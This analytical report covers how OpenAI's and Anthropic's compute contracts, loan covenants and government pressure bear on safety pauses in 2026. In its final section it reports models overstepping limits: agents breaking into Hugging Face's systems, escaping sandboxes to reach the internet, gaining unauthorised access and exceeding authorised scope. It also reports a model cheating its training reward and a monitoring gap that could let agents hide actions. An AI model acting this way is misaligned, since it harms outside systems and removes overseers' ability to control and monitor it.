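In mid-2025, Oracle disclosed a cloud contract worth $30 billion a year. Several news outlets identified the customer as OpenAI, and one reported that OpenAI would lease about 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to RCR Wireless News' *That $30 billion a year Oracle deal?* (2025). In September, the Wall Street Journal reported a larger sum of $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, about six times OpenAI's revenue at the time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*.

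Both reports concern 4.5 gigawatts, so they probably describe the same deal. The price may have risen over the summer, or $30 billion may have been the figure for an early year, before all the data centres open.

Oracle confirmed in November 2026 that it has an infrastructure contract with OpenAI, but the statement that Dina quotes gives no price or length. The capacity of 4.5 gigawatts is less doubtful, because CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* describes it as the two companies' own plan. This is in addition to the capacity at Abilene, the first site of Stargate, the US data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners launched in January 2025.

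Oracle's accounts make the reported price believable. Its backlog grew by $317 billion in the quarter to August 2025, partly because of this deal. By May 2026, OpenAI accounted for more than half of the $638 billion backlog, according to a Bank of America estimate in Artvoice's *ORCL Stock Is Down Despite A Record Quarter*. That would be more than $319 billion, enough to include a $300 billion contract and some smaller ones.

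Neither company has published the contract's terms, but the backlog is also some evidence of what they are. Under US accounting rules, a supplier can generally count future revenue only for the period in which the customer can't end the contract without a substantial penalty. If the backlog includes the full $300 billion, OpenAI would probably owe such a penalty for leaving. It isn't clear from the total whether OpenAI would owe less in a month when it used less compute.

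### Why lenders preferred Oracle

OpenAI first tried to finance its own data centres. In 2025 its staff looked for sites that could each support 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, and its executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centres and lease them to OpenAI. They gave up these ideas because OpenAI would have paid a significant premium to borrow, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, citing The Information. Lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

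A company that builds a data centre usually borrows against the rent it expects, so its lenders want a tenant that will keep paying for many years. OpenAI was losing money and had told investors not to expect a profit until 2029. Oracle had other income that it could put towards the rent if OpenAI stopped paying. Its revenue in the year to May 2026 was $67.4 billion, including $19.8 billion for supporting software that customers already used (Oracle, 2026).

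By signing the leases, Oracle therefore took on much of the risk that the landlords' lenders would otherwise have carried. In its annual report, Oracle (2026) warned that if a key customer could not pay, Oracle "could be locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" without matching revenue. It added that its long-term leases typically don't match its customer contracts in length or price. Even if OpenAI paid every bill for five years and then left, Oracle might still owe rent on the buildings.

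OpenAI carries some of the construction risk too, because the two companies reportedly share cost overruns and savings. OpenAI also controls the design of a one-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, that it doesn't own. SB Energy will build and run the campus. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank, its main partner in Stargate, each announced a $500 million investment in SB Energy.

### Oracle's debts and its claim to be fully funded

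Oracle's accounts for 31 August 2026 show a backlog of $664 billion and borrowings of $125.34 billion, the figures that press reports often give. Of the borrowings, $7.6 billion is due within a year and $117.7 billion is due later. The borrowings figure excludes more than $30 billion of lease liabilities and the $10 billion of notes that Oracle sold in November.

Oracle's backlog has grown almost fivefold since May 2025. According to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Oracle Corp Earnings Call*, Oracle attributed the autumn 2025 increase to Meta, Nvidia and other customers, and presented it as progress towards a more varied customer base.

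| End of | Backlog | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $138 billion | RCR Wireless News |
| August 2025 | $455 billion | Oracle |
| November 2025 | $523 billion | AllMind AI |
| February 2026 | $553 billion | Oracle |
| May 2026 | $638 billion | Oracle |
| August 2026 | $664 billion | Oracle |

Customers now help pay for the construction. In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle received $11.4 billion in prepayments that its accounts treat partly as loans, because customers pay long before they receive the service. Even with this money, Oracle's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $5.4 billion. Without it, the gap would have been about $16.8 billion. Oracle did not name the customers, so OpenAI's share is unknown. In most of that quarter's new contracts, the customer either paid in advance or brought its own hardware, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*.

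Half of the $20 billion that Oracle raised in November came from shares, sold at $116 each, and half from notes. The notes pay 7–8.5% interest, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, so they will cost Oracle $700–850 million a year. On 20 November, Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract, including finance from its vendors. Its shares closed that day at $101.17, about 13% below the price investors had paid earlier that month, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026).

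The claim is plausible, but it assumes that Oracle's customers will pay. According to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026), Oracle had told investors that it would raise no more than this $20 billion from the markets for its investments up to fiscal 2030, on top of the $20 billion of shares it sold over the summer. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on buildings and equipment in the summer quarter, and at that rate the November money would last about two months.

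Most of the remaining money has to come from vendors, prepayments and fees for data centres already running. Oracle doesn't expect its operations to cover its capital spending until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027. "Fully funded" therefore seems to mean that Oracle can finish building if its customers, including OpenAI, pay on schedule.

### What CoreWeave promised its lenders

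Oracle's bondholders lend to the whole company. CoreWeave also borrows through subsidiaries that hold particular customer contracts. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) changes a loan that two subsidiaries took out in July 2025, with Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG as lead arrangers. The loan depends on OpenAI because one subsidiary holds CoreWeave's rights under a single OpenAI order, called Phoenix 1. The order falls under CoreWeave and OpenAI's master services agreement of March 2025, not the later one that CoreWeave published. CoreWeave is the guarantor, but the amendment doesn't show how much of the loan it guarantees.

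Every month, the borrower must have a contract realization ratio of at least 0.85. This ratio is the amount the subsidiaries billed or received under the OpenAI contract over three months, divided by the amount a financial model predicted. To use invented figures, if the model predicted $300 million and the subsidiaries billed $240 million, the ratio would be 0.80. CoreWeave could raise it to 0.85 by adding $15 million of its own money. Since 28 October 2026, it may use such top-ups in no more than three months out of any four, so they can cover a short dip but not a lasting cut.

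The test compares billings with the cash forecast in the model for a year later. The amendment calls this a "net 360 basis", which suggests that OpenAI has about 360 days to pay each bill. If so, a fall in billings lets the lenders see a cash shortfall coming about a year ahead.

A second test, which begins in October 2027, requires the subsidiaries to have a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.40. This normally means $1.40 of available cash for every dollar of debt payments due, so a borrower exactly at that level could lose about 29% of its cash and still cover its debt payments. The amendment also sets a minimum liquidity amount, or cash cushion, of $100 million until August 2027. The minimum later falls to $75 million and then $50 million.

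The lenders also have some control over changes to "material project contracts", which almost certainly include Phoenix 1. The subsidiaries may not agree to a material change that harms the lenders. For other changes that matter to the lenders, the subsidiaries need the consent of Morgan Stanley and MUFG, unless a bank has given up half or more of its original share of the loan. The banks may not refuse unreasonably. These limits cover how the other company performs its obligations as well as the wording of the contract, so CoreWeave could not get around them by leaving the contract unchanged and excusing OpenAI from two months of fees.

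The amendment has no visible rule for what happens if OpenAI defaults or ends the order. Such rules normally appear in the main credit agreement, which dates from July 2025. Loans of this kind commonly treat the loss of the main customer as a default, or require early repayment unless the borrower finds a replacement.

A partly redacted passage may bear on this. Before each new drawing on the loan, an officer must certify something about the terms and conditions in a later amendment to Phoenix 1, and the borrower must notify the lenders about matters under the same terms. The lenders evidently wanted early warning of something in OpenAI's order, but CoreWeave redacted what it was.

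### How a lower payment would reach the lenders

If OpenAI paused training and left the Phoenix 1 machines idle but kept paying, the lenders would lose nothing, because the tests measure billings and cash, not whether the machines are used.

Suppose instead that OpenAI asked to pay half price for six months and CoreWeave was willing. The sequence would probably be as follows:

1. CoreWeave asks its lenders to accept the change. If they refuse, it must turn OpenAI down or breach the loan agreement.
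2. If they accept but leave the tests as they are, billings fall. Assuming that billings had matched the model until then, a single month at half price brings the three-month ratio down to 0.83, below the minimum.
3. CoreWeave tops up the subsidiaries from its own funds for three months.
4. In the fourth month it can't use a top-up, and the borrower fails the test.
5. The lenders can then typically demand immediate repayment, and turn to the machines and to CoreWeave's guarantee if they don't receive it.

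Lenders who had accepted the lower price would probably also relax the test, perhaps for a fee or a higher interest rate. CoreWeave would then want OpenAI to pay that cost.

If OpenAI stopped paying, the first test might not detect it, because unpaid bills count towards the ratio. CoreWeave would then have to cover the loan payments from its other income. It could suspend the service if the order's terms resembled those of its later OpenAI agreement, but the ratio would fall if it also stopped charging some or all of the fees.

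Oracle's lenders are less directly exposed to OpenAI. Oracle must repay its bonds and pay its rent whatever OpenAI does, so its shareholders would bear the first losses. At the reported average of $60 billion a year, two months of missed fees would cost Oracle $10 billion, compared with about $37 billion of cash and securities at the end of August. A year at half price would cost $30 billion, roughly the free cash flow that Oracle is aiming for in fiscal 2029. Oracle would save little on expenses, because the chips and buildings cost almost as much when idle.

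Oracle would then have to slow its construction or borrow more. It warned in its annual report that a lower credit rating could raise its interest costs, affect the terms of its data-centre leases and force it to provide more collateral. Its landlords and their lenders would lose money only if Oracle itself could no longer pay.

### Who has the stronger hand

If OpenAI became unable to pay, Oracle and CoreWeave would probably rather accept less than see it fail. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog, and Oracle can't easily return the chips or cancel the leases. Finding new tenants for all 4.5 gigawatts planned for OpenAI could take years. That is more than five times the 850 megawatts Oracle delivered in the quarter it reported in September, which was itself almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. If CoreWeave really gives OpenAI 360 days to pay, OpenAI could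 also owe it up to a year's fees at any time.

But this bargaining power comes from the risk that OpenAI won't pay. A developer that pauses for safety while it still has plenty of money can't convincingly threaten to default. Its suppliers would know that it could pay, and could sue if it refused. A deliberate default would also frighten the investors and other suppliers that OpenAI needs. OpenAI would gain this power only by getting into serious financial trouble, which would also make it harder to hold back a profitable model.

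The state of the compute market matters as much as the size of the debt. AlphaSense reports that Oracle's GPUs were 97.9% in use in the summer of 2026 and that Oracle renewed or resold capacity at a 20% premium. While demand stays that high, Oracle might let OpenAI give up some machines at little cost, because another customer would pay more for them. OpenAI would save money, but a competitor might get the machines, and OpenAI might not get them back after the pause. If compute became plentiful, OpenAI could press harder for lower fees, but Oracle would be less able to afford the reduction. The 20% premium is weak evidence of what Oracle could charge after a large withdrawal, because several gigawatts coming onto the market at once could push prices down.

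Separate lenders make a deal even harder to reach. CoreWeave might accept lower fees to keep its largest customers, but a bank that has lent against one order cares mainly about that order. OpenAI would have to persuade both, and each could wait for the other to give up more.

### The Abilene expansion

In early 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a possible expansion of their Abilene campus to 2 gigawatts, reportedly after financing trouble and changes in OpenAI's needs. Bloomberg had reported in July 2025 that the companies' deal included the possible expansion, according to RCR Wireless News.

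Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI changed similarly. In September 2025, the two companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. By early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia was moving towards a $30 billion investment that did not depend on those installations.

Both cases show that the companies can revise very large plans before signing a binding contract, but not that OpenAI could reduce a commitment it has already signed. A merely possible expansion would not have counted towards Oracle's backlog, which rose by $85 billion in the three months after February 2026. The companies also kept their wider target, which CNA still reported as 4.5 gigawatts in November.

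The reported reasons for dropping the expansion were money and OpenAI's technical needs, not safety. Still, a developer that wanted to be able to slow down could keep the same freedom by signing contracts for less of its future capacity. It would then risk losing the sites to a competitor, and lenders would be unlikely to finance construction until a tenant had signed.

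## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic: pressure through suppliers

A compute supplier can also face pressure from its other customers, and the US government is one of the largest customers. In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on the military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. As worded, the ban would have covered Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the Pentagon.

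### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In July 2025, with these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

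That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

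On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had other vendors who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they didn't, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the wider ban on X. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

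### The argument against private limits

The government has a serious argument. Elected officials decide what the military may do, within laws that Congress passes and courts enforce, and a software company has no such mandate. If a supplier forbids a lawful use, it sets a rule that no legislature adopted. The limit could also interfere with an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that the company's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception.

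Michael told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the Pentagon's supply chain is full of weapons developers, so a tool they can't use for weapons development is a risk to it (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His description of Anthropic's terms also mentioned battlefield management, which made it broader than the two limits in the court record.

This argument would be strongest if every capable developer imposed the same limits, because private companies would then decide what the military could do. But by Hegseth's own account, the Pentagon had alternatives. The argument justifies buying from another developer, and perhaps keeping Claude out of the products that contractors build for the Pentagon, but it doesn't justify forcing a company to stop renting computers to Anthropic.

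### What the government's measures forbid

Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, each based on a different procurement law. It had to challenge them in separate courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The two letters and the two social media posts make four measures in total.

| Measure | What it forbids | Would it stop a cloud company from selling compute to Anthropic? | Position in November 2026 |
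|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | No | A California court ruled against it |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | "Any commercial activity" with Anthropic by companies that do business with the military | Yes, if the company also sells to the military | The same court ruled against it; the government concedes that no statute supports it |
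| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems | Apparently not | The same court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Anthropic's products in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Apparently not | In force; an appeals court upheld it |

The formal designations concern what the Pentagon buys. They keep Claude out of its systems, whether Anthropic sells it directly or a contractor builds it into another product. When Amazon rents machines to Anthropic, Anthropic is the buyer, and nothing it makes enters a Pentagon system. The designations do affect cloud companies as resellers, since those companies can't supply Claude for Pentagon work.

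Government lawyers read the § 3252 designation narrowly in court. According to Wiley, they said military contractors could still use Claude in commercial work and in work for other federal agencies. They also said a contractor could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. None of these statements directly addresses selling compute to Anthropic, but it would be strange if a contractor could buy from Anthropic for its commercial business and not sell to it.

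Hegseth's post makes no such distinctions. The commercial activity it bans includes renting out a data centre, reselling Claude and buying Anthropic's shares. Although the government conceded that the ban had no basis in statute, Hegseth had not withdrawn it by the August ruling. At an earlier hearing, the government's lawyer had declined to accept an injunction against it and said that the Pentagon "will take action as needed".

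A ban without legal force can still work if companies obey it out of caution. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors. It could have enforced the ban by quietly denying future contracts to companies that ignored it, and a cloud company that lost a bid would have had trouble proving why.

Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled them, but the government argued in California that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer did order staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

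### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft did

There is no public evidence that any supplier withheld compute from Anthropic because of the dispute. In early March, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but those statements did not address the machines Anthropic rents. Microsoft also filed a brief in California supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary halt to the designation.

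The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket in the separate Washington case lists no brief from any of the three companies in its own name. But TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), which three other technology associations joined, supported Anthropic. In California, the associations told Judge Lin that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

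Anthropic had to show harm to win an injunction, so it had a strong reason to tell Judge Lin about any supplier that had cut it off. Yet the business losses in her account are all in sales. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue if the measures took full effect.

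Later contracts are stronger evidence. The § 4713 designation has applied since March. In that time, Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon began, SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic, and Microsoft's minimum kept growing even after an appeals court upheld the designation. Anthropic complained that the three cloud companies would not provide all the capacity it wanted, but linked this to competition. Still, it would be hard to detect whether a supplier had quietly moved Anthropic down its waiting list to please the Pentagon.

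Suppliers faced the broad ban for a much shorter time. It was in force for about five weeks, from 27 February until Judge Lin's preliminary injunction took effect on 2 April.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not at a company that openly insists on its contract terms.

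The government's changing explanations hurt its case. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access a model after delivering it to the Pentagon. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

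The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more willing to defer to the Pentagon, and in April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's supply of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

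The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would use them to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

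The two rulings are compatible because the statutes differ. Judge Lin required some reason to suspect sabotage and found none. Section 4713 also covers a supplier that may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, restrictions that a supplier imposes openly are enough to justify a designation. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could designate them on similar grounds if it considered the refusals a threat to its work.

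Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation was still in force on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's preliminary injunction was on hold in August, pending the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

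### What protected the commitment

Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms before the deadline, and it chose to refuse even though it stood to lose a lot of business. But it had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, so the commitment it defended was narrow.

The contract helped, since the Pentagon could not remove the two limits without Anthropic's consent. But the limits are hard to enforce, because Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. Outsiders can't check whether that use stayed within the limits.

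It is much less clear that contracts protected Anthropic's compute. Its cloud contracts are private, and no supplier is known to have tried to leave one over the dispute. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI allows suspension on official demand only if the demand is legally binding. A similar clause would have been useful to Anthropic, because a post on X with no statute behind it would probably not have met that test.

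In the five weeks before the injunction, the suppliers' own interests probably mattered most. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total. Anthropic had promised Microsoft alone $30 billion, and Amazon and Google owned large stakes in Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the suppliers have other government business to protect, but dropping Anthropic would clearly have been expensive. They also had good legal grounds to expect the ban to fail.

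The courts then removed the broad ban, but partly on free-speech grounds that might not help every developer. Judge Lin relied on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about a New York official accused of pressing insurers to cut ties with the gun lobby group because of its views. The ruling limits a government's power to silence a critic by threatening companies that do business with that critic. A developer that refused a military use without criticising anyone would have a weaker free-speech claim, though it could still argue that the government had exceeded its statutory powers.

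These protections would all be weaker against a private request to a supplier that can freely end its contract, as SpaceX can from early 2027. SpaceX also sells rocket launches to the military, so it may have more to lose by defying the Pentagon than by dropping Anthropic. If an official privately asked SpaceX to give notice, Anthropic might never learn of the request and would have no published order to challenge in court.

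## Pauses and policy changes in 2026 under fixed compute bills

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work for safety reasons in 2026, while their suppliers kept charging them. That February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. These events can help test the worry that a developer with large fixed bills will avoid pausing, or end a pause too soon.

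Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. The model works on each task inside an "environment", such as a simulated computer network. A capable model may learn to cheat the scoring system, or break out of the environment and reach real computers.

### The pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the dates of OpenAI's September pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) is the source for the report on GPT-6.1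 Astra.

| Developer | What it stopped | Start | End or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the RL environments used in production | April | About a month |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | After an incident in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Not stated | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | Announced on 7 August | Released on 3 September |
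| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | After incidents reported on 30 July | Several weeks; some still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models | About 20 September | RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September | Shelved |

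OpenAI's summer pauses followed a July cybersecurity test in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. The hold on its largest RL run lasted at least ten days after OpenAI announced it on 18 August, and may have lasted more than a month in total.

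OpenAI had also restricted one model for a different reason. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model trained for long-running tasks and used by a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, so the company paused access and built new tests from the failures.

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, because the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. It released the model two days later but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the planned timing had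 been unclear, so outsiders can't calculate how many weeks of sales OpenAI gave up.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but that is probably an error for 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause ending on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents probe its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and barred internet access for frontier training.

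OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. The evidence on whether 11 days was long enough therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

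According to the Reuters report, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In late October thezvi was looking ahead to version 6.2, which suggests OpenAI had decided to skip 6.1 rather than release it late.

In the summer, Anthropic paused some of its work after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by outside evaluators. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended the riskier RL environments while it built a system to detect escape attempts. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post, argues that the RL pause was plausibly much more expensive than the pause in evaluations, and that neither company came close to a full stop.

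Anthropic had also interrupted its work earlier in the year, without a public incident forcing it to. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of cheating. During the April freeze it flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic thus put off work that brings in revenue in the same months that its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon began.

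### The policy change of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

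Anthropic gave competition as its reason. The passage that Axios quotes begins with a case in which "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures", and the worry is about what other developers would do meanwhile. A company might prefer to give this reason in public even if money owed to suppliers also mattered.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic says missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it but calls them "no hard commitments". The company also promises a Risk Report every three to six months.

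Anthropic warned investors that it might soon reach the policy's threshold for AI-driven progress. This appears to be the same as the threshold for automated research, at which, according to GovAI's description, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant roadmap goals but not to stop training. The pauses of the following summer, and their length, therefore depended largely on management's judgement.

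### What Anthropic told investors about safety and control

Anthropic warned investors that caution could cost them money because its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors, according to a passage quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also warned that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

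Companies write such warnings mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of what Anthropic intends. They do make it harder for a shareholder who loses money because Anthropic delayed a model to claim that the company hid the possibility. But warning that safety might reduce revenue doesn't commit Anthropic to accepting the loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that Anthropic offers no assurance that it will achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. thezvi thinks the document plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

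Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors similar discretion. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasted this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation can weigh other interests and has wide leeway in deciding how to measure them, according to the experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Directors could use that leeway to justify either pausing or carrying on. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the "real test" will come when the public benefit is costly.

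The Long-Term Benefit Trust should make a cautious decision easier, because its financially disinterested trustees appoint four of the seven directors. But the seven co-founders effectively control the other three seats, and they can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines founders and employees acting together to neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months.

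Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The company's structure therefore protects the founders well against impatient outside shareholders, but offers much less protection if the founders become impatient.

### The argument that fixed bills weaken commitments

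Under long-term compute contracts, the argument goes, a developer owes payments whether or not it trains, and it needs revenue from new models to make them. Its managers and investors know this and act on it, so over time the developer loosens its conditions for pausing or keeps its pauses short. Each step is plausible, but the events of 2026 support some better than others.

### Paying for machines during a pause

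Anthropic's minimum commitments support the claim that payments continue regardless. Mills notes that Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic also warned investors that if it failed to meet certain obligations, other creditors might demand early repayment, and its access to computing infrastructure could be at risk.

But a fixed compute bill is less of a burden if the machines are doing something useful, and both companies had other uses for theirs. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its hardened environments first, and continued with smaller training runs and evaluations. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. The new safeguards need compute too. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. The agents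 that attacked OpenAI's defences in September also used a lot of compute. Because the pauses applied to research, OpenAI could keep serving customers with the models it had already released.

OpenAI could restart an Astra workload only after moving it to a more secure environment, and on 18 August a significant number had not yet restarted. OpenAI was probably short of engineering time at that point, so some machines may well have stood idle. It wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure and did not separate unused compute from lost time or staff costs.

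The waste was probably modest in these cases because each company stopped some kinds of work and continued others. A total halt to training would free far more capacity, and safety research could hardly use all of it. The developer would then depend on higher demand for its existing models.

### The need for revenue from new models

Older models lose their value quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The same article cites Morningstar data showing that prices for AI text processing have fallen 97% since the end of 2024, and an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If a developer released nothing for four months, its customers might compare its best product with one they could download for free.

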